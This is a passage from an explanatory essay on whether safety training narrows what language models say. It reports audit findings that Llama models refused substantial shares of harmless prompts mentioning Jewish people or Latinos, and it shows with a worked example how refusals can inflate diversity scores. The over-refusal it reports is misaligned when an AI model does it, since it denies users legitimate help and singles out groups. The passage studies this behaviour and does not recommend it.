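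Efforts to prevent biased answers might also narrow what a model says about particular groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. The earlier Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish. These false refusals don't show whether the answers users did receive had become more alike. The audit also compared finished models, so its results don't show whether particular training data caused the refusals. West and Potts's work on creativity has the same problem, because their aligned models had gone through all of post-training.

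Indirect evidence is mixed. Safety examples made up only about 3% of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, which suggests that most of the model's narrowing had other causes. But Dierking and colleagues found that training a model towards one side of a value changed its choices on subjects left out of the training, so a small set of examples could affect outputs well beyond its own topic.

Any test would need to remove refusals before measuring diversity, because they can raise the score even when the model's answers are no more varied. Suppose a model gives 16 good but similar answers to a harmless prompt, each at an embedding distance of 0.2 from the others. If safety training replaces four of them with identical refusals that lie 0.8 from every remaining answer, the average pairwise distance rises from 0.20 to 0.43.
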